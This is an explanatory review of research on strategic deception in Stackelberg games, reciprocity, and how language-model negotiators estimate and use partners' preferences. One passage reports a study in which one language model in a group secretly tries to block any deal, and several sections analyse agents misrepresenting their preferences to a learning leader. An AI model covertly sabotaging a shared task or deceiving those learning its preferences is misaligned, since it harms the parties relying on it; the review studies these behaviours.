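Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, give an example with rangers who can patrol one of two areas and a poacher who attacks one of them. Depending on black-market prices, the poacher is equally likely to be type A or type B, and only he knows which. His payoffs are:

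| | Poacher attacks area 1 | Poacher attacks area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Rangers in area 1** | −1 | 1/3 for type A, 1 for type B |
| **Rangers in area 2** | 3 for type A, 1 for type B | −1 |

The rangers get about 1 for catching the poacher and −1 for missing him. Against type A, they do best by patrolling area 1 three quarters of the time, which gives them 0.5 on average and the poacher 0. Against type B, they do best by dividing their time equally, and both sides get 0.

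To learn the attacker's type, the rangers could patrol area 1 for three fifths of the time and see what he does. An honest type A would attack area 1, worth 0.6 to him, and an honest type B would attack area 2. But a type A who attacks area 2 looks like a type B. He loses 0.8 by doing this, since he gets −0.2 instead of 0.6. The rangers then divide their time equally, and he attacks area 1 for an average of 1 per round instead of 0, which far outweighs the loss if the game lasts long enough.

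The rangers can reduce the benefit of lying by waiting before they use what they learn. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, consider a follower who values each round at γ times the one before, where γ is below 1. If his answer has no effect for *D* rounds, and he can gain at most 1 per round after that, a lie can gain him at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{D}}{1-\gamma}$$

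If the poacher's γ is 0.9, a lie that takes effect in the next round gains him 9, far more than the 0.8 he loses by telling it. If the rangers wait 24 rounds, the lie gains him slightly less than 0.8, so he does better to answer honestly.

The follower may still lie when doing so barely lowers his payoff, so the leader's learning method must tolerate small errors. Haghtalab and colleagues designed methods that do this for several kinds of game. In security games like this one, the leader's total loss is the sum of a term that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds and a term proportional to 1/(1 − γ). The second term is ten times larger for a γ of 0.99 than for 0.9, so the method is much less useful against a very patient follower.

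In *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026) study a leader and a follower who cares about all rounds equally. The leader announces how she will estimate a number that only the follower knows, and how her estimate will affect what she does. He would prefer her to believe a different number. A budget limits how far his actions can depart, in total, from his best response to her current policy. If the budget is small, her total loss grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. If it is larger, her total loss grows in proportion to the budget. If the budget grows in proportion to the number of rounds, her average loss per round does not approach zero, however she makes her estimates.

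Preferences are hard to infer from strategic behaviour because accurate estimates make imitation worthwhile. If the leader could reliably distinguish two similar followers, one of them could act like the other to move her estimate towards the number he prefers, so she cannot be accurate about both. However, Güçlü and colleagues assume a fixed rule for turning her estimate into action, and a leader who can change that rule may be able to make honesty the follower's best choice.

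The rangers can do so by announcing in advance how they will treat each type. They keep the same patrols, except that for type B they spend very slightly more than half their time in area 1. A real type B then prefers to attack area 2. A type A who pretends to be type B must also attack area 2, which gives him −1/3 on average, so he does better to be honest. The rangers get 0.2475 on average across the two types, compared with 0 if the attacker deceives them and 0.25 if they could see his type.

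Such a plan may be very hard to find in larger games. Gan and colleagues proved that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find even a reasonable approximation to the best plan in every case. Working out how to deceive the leader is easier. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) shows that a follower who can pretend to have any payoffs can always efficiently compute which ones would serve him best.

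These results concern the worst cases, and typical games may be more favourable to the leader. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) finds that in most games, a leader who starts without the follower's information can still learn effectively against him.

An agent may deceive others about its preferences even when both sides could gain from a deal. *Learning in Repeated Multi-Objective Stackelberg Games with Payoff Manipulation* (2025) describes a leader who gives up part of her own payoff to make an action more attractive to the follower, which can leave both better off. The leader learns what the follower wants from the offers he accepts, so he may refuse a good offer to get a better one.

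Deception can also help the person deceived. In one of Güçlü and colleagues' examples, the leader's method gives estimates that are too close to zero, and a little manipulation by the follower moves them nearer to the truth. Gan and colleagues give another example, based on the prisoner's dilemma. Both players get −1 if both cooperate and −2 if neither does, but each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. A leader who knows the follower's real payoffs will therefore refuse to cooperate, and both will get −2. If the follower convinces her that he values mutual cooperation at 1, she will commit to cooperating. He then has to cooperate to keep up the pretence, and both get −1.

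## Does knowing a partner's preferences lead to better joint outcomes?

In one game, Row and Column both get their highest payoff once Row knows that Column wants C. In the prisoner's dilemma, knowing the payoffs is not enough to make the players cooperate. Two players who care about each other's payoffs can do better, but a player who cares about everyone is easy to exploit, so it helps to know whether the other player cares in return.

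Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built an agent that does this. Their Bayesian Reciprocator values another player's payoff in proportion to its belief that the other player is also a reciprocator:

$$U_i = R_i + \sum_{j \neq i} B_{ij} R_j$$

Here $R_i$ is the agent's own payoff, $R_j$ is player *j*'s payoff, and $B_{ij}$ is the probability the agent assigns to *j* being a reciprocator.

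Suppose a donor can either pay 1 to give the other player 3, or do nothing. Alice decides first, then Bob. Bob thinks Alice is a reciprocator with probability 0.5, selfish with probability 0.25, and an altruist, who values everyone's payoff equally, with probability 0.25. Alice thinks the same about him. If she is a reciprocator, giving is worth −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 to her, so she gives. An altruist would also give, and a selfish player would not. If nobody makes mistakes, Bob's posterior that Alice is a reciprocator after he sees her gift is

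$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.25} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

If Bob is a reciprocator too, giving in return is worth −1 + 3 × 2/3 = 1 to him, so he gives, and both end up with 2 instead of 0. Giving is worthwhile for him whenever he puts the probability that Alice is a reciprocator above 1/3. If Alice had kept her money, he would have concluded that she was selfish and kept his.

The agent also considers what its partner believes about it. Suppose Bob goes first and keeps his money by mistake. Alice will think he is almost certainly selfish, so she will keep hers even if she is a reciprocator. Bob can work out that a reciprocator and a selfish player would both do this, so his belief that she is a reciprocator rises to about 2/3, and he gives on his next turn. A player who copied her last move would have retaliated.

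Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated populations of ten players in which the types that earned more tended to spread. The costs, benefits and number of options changed with every decision. With a 2.5% chance of acting by mistake, selfish players did best when each pair interacted fewer than three times, and reciprocators became the most common type at three or more interactions. In nine-round games, reciprocators outcompeted selfish players when the error rate was below 30%.

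When players met only once but watched everyone else's interactions, cooperation survived error rates above 20%. But selfish players took over once players misperceived 7.5% of what they saw. Misperception does more harm because it can leave two players with different beliefs while each assumes the other saw the same thing.

These simulations are good evidence that inferring a partner's motives can raise joint payoffs, but the inference is easy. Everyone knows the payoffs, so an agent has to infer only how much the others care about one another. Each agent also starts with a complete list of the types in the population. Real partners also differ in what they enjoy, and separating that from altruism can require observing how they treat several others.

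Better knowledge can even end cooperation here. A reciprocator that becomes certain its partner is an altruist stops giving, because it no longer believes the partner is a reciprocator. Each gift it withholds raises its own payoff by 1 and lowers the altruist's by 3.

### Estimating preferences during a negotiation

Negotiators usually have to learn the other parties' preferences while bargaining. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better estimates of those preferences help. Six parties, all played by the language model GPT-4.1, negotiated over a sports facility. Of the 720 possible deals, 21 suited at least five parties, including the two with a veto, and only three suited all six.

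Their method keeps a list of hypotheses about how much each party cares about each issue and which options it prefers. It updates these hypotheses using the party's offers and what the party says. It interprets the offers by assuming that a party asks for a lot at first and gradually concedes. A language model converts what the party says into simple statements such as "this issue matters to them", and the method treats the probability of such a statement as proportional to the issue's weight. For example, if two equally likely hypotheses give the budget weights of 0.6 and 0.2, hearing that the budget matters raises the probability of the first to 0.75.

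Konishi and colleagues ran 500 negotiations with each method. The table shows the results when every party used the same method. The last column is the mean squared error in one party's estimates of the others' scores.

| Estimation method | All six agree | At least five agree | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 76% | – |
| Language model guesses the scores directly | 32% | 69% | 163 |
| Bayesian, from offers only | 56% | 92% | 189 |
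| Bayesian, from offers and talk | 62% | 89% | 159 |

Most of the improvement came from Bayesian estimation. Taking into account what the parties said raised the rate of full agreement by a further six percentage points. Direct guesses were more accurate than estimates from offers alone, yet they led to far fewer agreements, fewer even than using no estimates, so average accuracy doesn't explain the differences. Direct guessing may do worse because it has no fixed rule for combining new evidence with old, so a party may keep changing its mind about what the others want.

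Even without preference estimation, somebody proposed an acceptable deal at some point in 97% of the negotiations, but the parties also needed to recognise it and still have it under consideration in the final round.

The method assumes that the parties' statements are broadly true, so a party that gains by misrepresenting its preferences could exploit it. Konishi and colleagues suggest giving less weight to statements that conflict with a party's offers, but they have not tested this.

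### Knowing a partner's priorities and using them

A more direct test is to tell negotiators what the other side wants. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had language models buy and sell cars, bargaining over ten terms such as price, delivery date and warranty. They gave some agents a ranked summary of the other side's priorities. A utility of 0 means that an agent would be equally happy to walk away, and 1 is its ideal deal. The main experiments used Qwen3-235B, with 100 negotiations in each condition:

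| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Total | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Informing both sides raised the total by only about 5%, and the seller did worse when it knew the buyer's priorities. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, also did worse as the seller when it had this information.

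Cosentino and colleagues tested whether the agents had understood the information by having a language model read the agents' written reasoning and list their beliefs about their partner. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the five features most important to the partner and the right direction, such as "wants a lower price". Informed buyers' accuracy passed 70% by the middle of the negotiation. This shows that they were thinking about their partner's actual preferences, but it is weak evidence that they can infer preferences, because the answers were in their instructions.

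The agents had trouble getting something in return for their concessions. Sellers tended to move towards what they thought the buyer wanted, usually without gaining on their own priorities. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to write a plan before each offer, naming something to give up, something to ask for in return, and the resulting package. This did not make the deals more efficient, and the share of informed negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%. The plans often made sense individually but conflicted with each other. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a larger down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replied by offering free accessories if the allowance went back down to $5,000.

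These experiments mainly test whether agents can use knowledge of the other side's preferences for their own gain. The instructions told informed agents to leave the other side just enough to accept and keep the rest. A seller that uses its knowledge to please the buyer has bargained badly for itself, but it may still have improved the joint outcome. Joint outcomes did improve somewhat when both sides had the information, with the average distance from the nearest Pareto-efficient deal falling from 0.084 to 0.053.

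However, these averages leave out negotiations that failed. If a failure counts as 0 for both sides, informing both agents raised the average total from 0.954 to 0.987 in the first experiment, but lowered it from 1.045 to 1.014 when Cosentino and colleagues repeated the two conditions for the planning experiment. The information improved the deals the agents reached, but it isn't clear that the agents were better off overall.

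Advice on how to use knowledge can help in other settings. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) studied groups of five language models that negotiated repeatedly while one member secretly tried to prevent any deal. The others identified the saboteur within a few games, but this alone did not significantly increase agreement. When the instructions also explained how to use trust in decisions, agreement rose by up to 23 percentage points. Instructions may have worked better here because ignoring a saboteur is simpler than trading across ten terms.

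### When exact knowledge reduces the joint gain

Newer models achieve more of the possible joint gain, even when one side lacks important information. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models negotiate supply contracts in which only the buyer knew the level of demand. The most capable models realised 98.9% of the possible joint profit, compared with 91.0% for the weakest group. The weaker models also accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, while the most capable models never did. The stronger models took more rounds, which suggests they found good contracts by trying out proposals. Across all the models, negotiations averaged about three rounds, compared with 1.25 for ideal bargainers, so better knowledge of the buyer could still save time.

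Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, varied what agents knew about each other and tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. In one task, two copies of the same model traded two kinds of goods. The agents knew either which good the other preferred or exactly how much each good was worth to it. These are the percentages of the possible joint gain that they realised:

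| Model | Knew the partner's ranking | Knew the partner's exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also did better with only the ranking. Models that already traded well tended to do worse with exact knowledge, while some that traded badly did better.

Knowing a partner's exact values can lower the joint gain. Suppose Ann has two apples and Ben has two pears. Ann values an apple at 1 and a pear at 3, and Ben values them the other way round. If they swap everything, each gains 4. But if Ann offers one apple for both pears and Ben accepts, she gains 5 and he gains 1, so their total gain is 6 instead of 8. If Ann knows only that Ben prefers apples, she can't tell whether he would accept this offer, but if she knows his exact values, she can see that he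 would still gain from it.

Erdogan and colleagues found that several models made more counteroffers of this kind when they had exact values. But every agent in the study had been told to maximise its own gain, and an agent with some concern for its partner might use the same knowledge differently. If Ann moves from the lopsided trade to the equal one, she loses 1 and Ben gains 3, the same amounts as in the gift game. If Ann is a reciprocator, she would therefore choose the equal trade if she thought the chance that Ben was one too was greater than 1/3.

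The losses were larger in auctions where three buyers and three sellers each named one final price. Claude Opus 5.5 agents realised 94.6% of the possible gains when they knew only how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked, but 64.1% when they knew the exact figures. For Grok 4.7 agents, the share fell from 97.4% to 62.1%. When agents knew how much the other side could concede, they held out for better prices, and many profitable trades failed because the buyer offered less than the seller demanded.

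Learning more can leave negotiators worse off, because each side's knowledge changes what it demands of the other. Someone who decides alone doesn't face this risk, because they can ignore what they have learned. A ranking of its partner's preferences was often enough for a strong model to find a good trade, and the exact values mainly helped it claim a larger share.

### Judging others by oneself

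Negotiators who are unsure what their partner wants may assume that their partner shares their preferences. *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found this in language models that bargained over five issues. The models reached a deal in 96.2% of 160 negotiations, but only 0.7% of the deals were Pareto-efficient. They identified their partner's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. In most deals, they failed to get the best result even on an issue where both sides wanted the same thing.

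Li and colleagues then gave a model the transcript of a finished negotiation and a private table of its own preferences. The model correctly named a negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time when its preferences matched the negotiator's and 51.6% of the time when they were opposed, even though the transcript was the same.

Pairs who estimated their partners' preferences more accurately reached only slightly better deals. Pairs in the more accurate half lost 20.0% of the possible joint value, and the others lost 21.3%. Because Li and colleagues measured accuracy after the negotiations, this difference doesn't show how much pairs would have gained from better estimates.

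The assumption that others are like oneself can still support cooperation if it is roughly true. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained agents that never see one another's rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then applies the same predictor to the others' experiences to estimate what it would have earned in their place. It includes these estimates in its own objective, for example by valuing the others' average estimated reward or penalizing inequality.

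Mohamed and colleagues compared these agents with selfish ones and with agents that could see everyone's true rewards. They used three games:

- In Escape Room, three of five agents must each pay 1 to pull a lever so that the other two can leave and earn 10 each.
- In Clean Up, agents eat apples, but the apples stop growing unless somebody cleans a river, which earns nothing.
- In Commons Harvest, apples grow back only if agents leave some uneaten.

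The table gives the group's total reward for the best version of each kind of agent, with settings chosen beforehand to maximise that total.

| Game | Selfish | Own reward model | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape Room | −0.3 | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| Clean Up | 248 | 1,512 | 1,530 |
| Commons Harvest | 211 | 416 | 744 |

The agents that used their own reward model matched those with true rewards in the first two games. The group totals don't show how unequally the rewards were shared. In both of the best Clean Up groups, the poorest agent earned nothing. An inequality-averse version collected 1,353 in total and its poorest agent earned about 250, while the corresponding agents with true rewards collected 964 and their poorest earned 96. That comparison is not quite fair, because only the first group also predicted one another's future rewards, which stopped an agent that was cleaning from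 looking worse off than it was. Adding these predictions had roughly doubled the first group's harvest.

In Commons Harvest, agents with their own reward model collected about twice as much as selfish agents, but far less than two kinds of agent with true rewards, which collected 657 and 744. Agents could fire a beam that reduced its target's reward by 50, while an apple was worth 1, and Mohamed and colleagues think this large penalty dominated what the reward model learned. In the true-reward groups, one agent took almost all the extra apples. In the group that collected 657, one of the seven agents took about 560.

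The agents in these games all had the same preferences, but Mohamed and colleagues also tested a version of Clean Up in which two of the five agents valued apples twice as much as the others. The groups that used their own reward model still collected about as much as those with true rewards, and their poorest agent earned more. Among agents that valued the others' average reward, for instance, the poorest earned 101, compared with 1 in the true-reward group.

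This is a weak test of what happens when tastes differ. Even the agents that could see the true rewards did not give more apples to those who valued them more, so the agents that couldn't see those rewards were at no disadvantage. All the agents also still wanted apples. An agent that has never enjoyed something cannot use its own experience to tell how much another agent enjoys it. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that an agent could start by assuming others share its tastes and correct that assumption by watching what they do, which would combine their method with inverse reinforcement learning.
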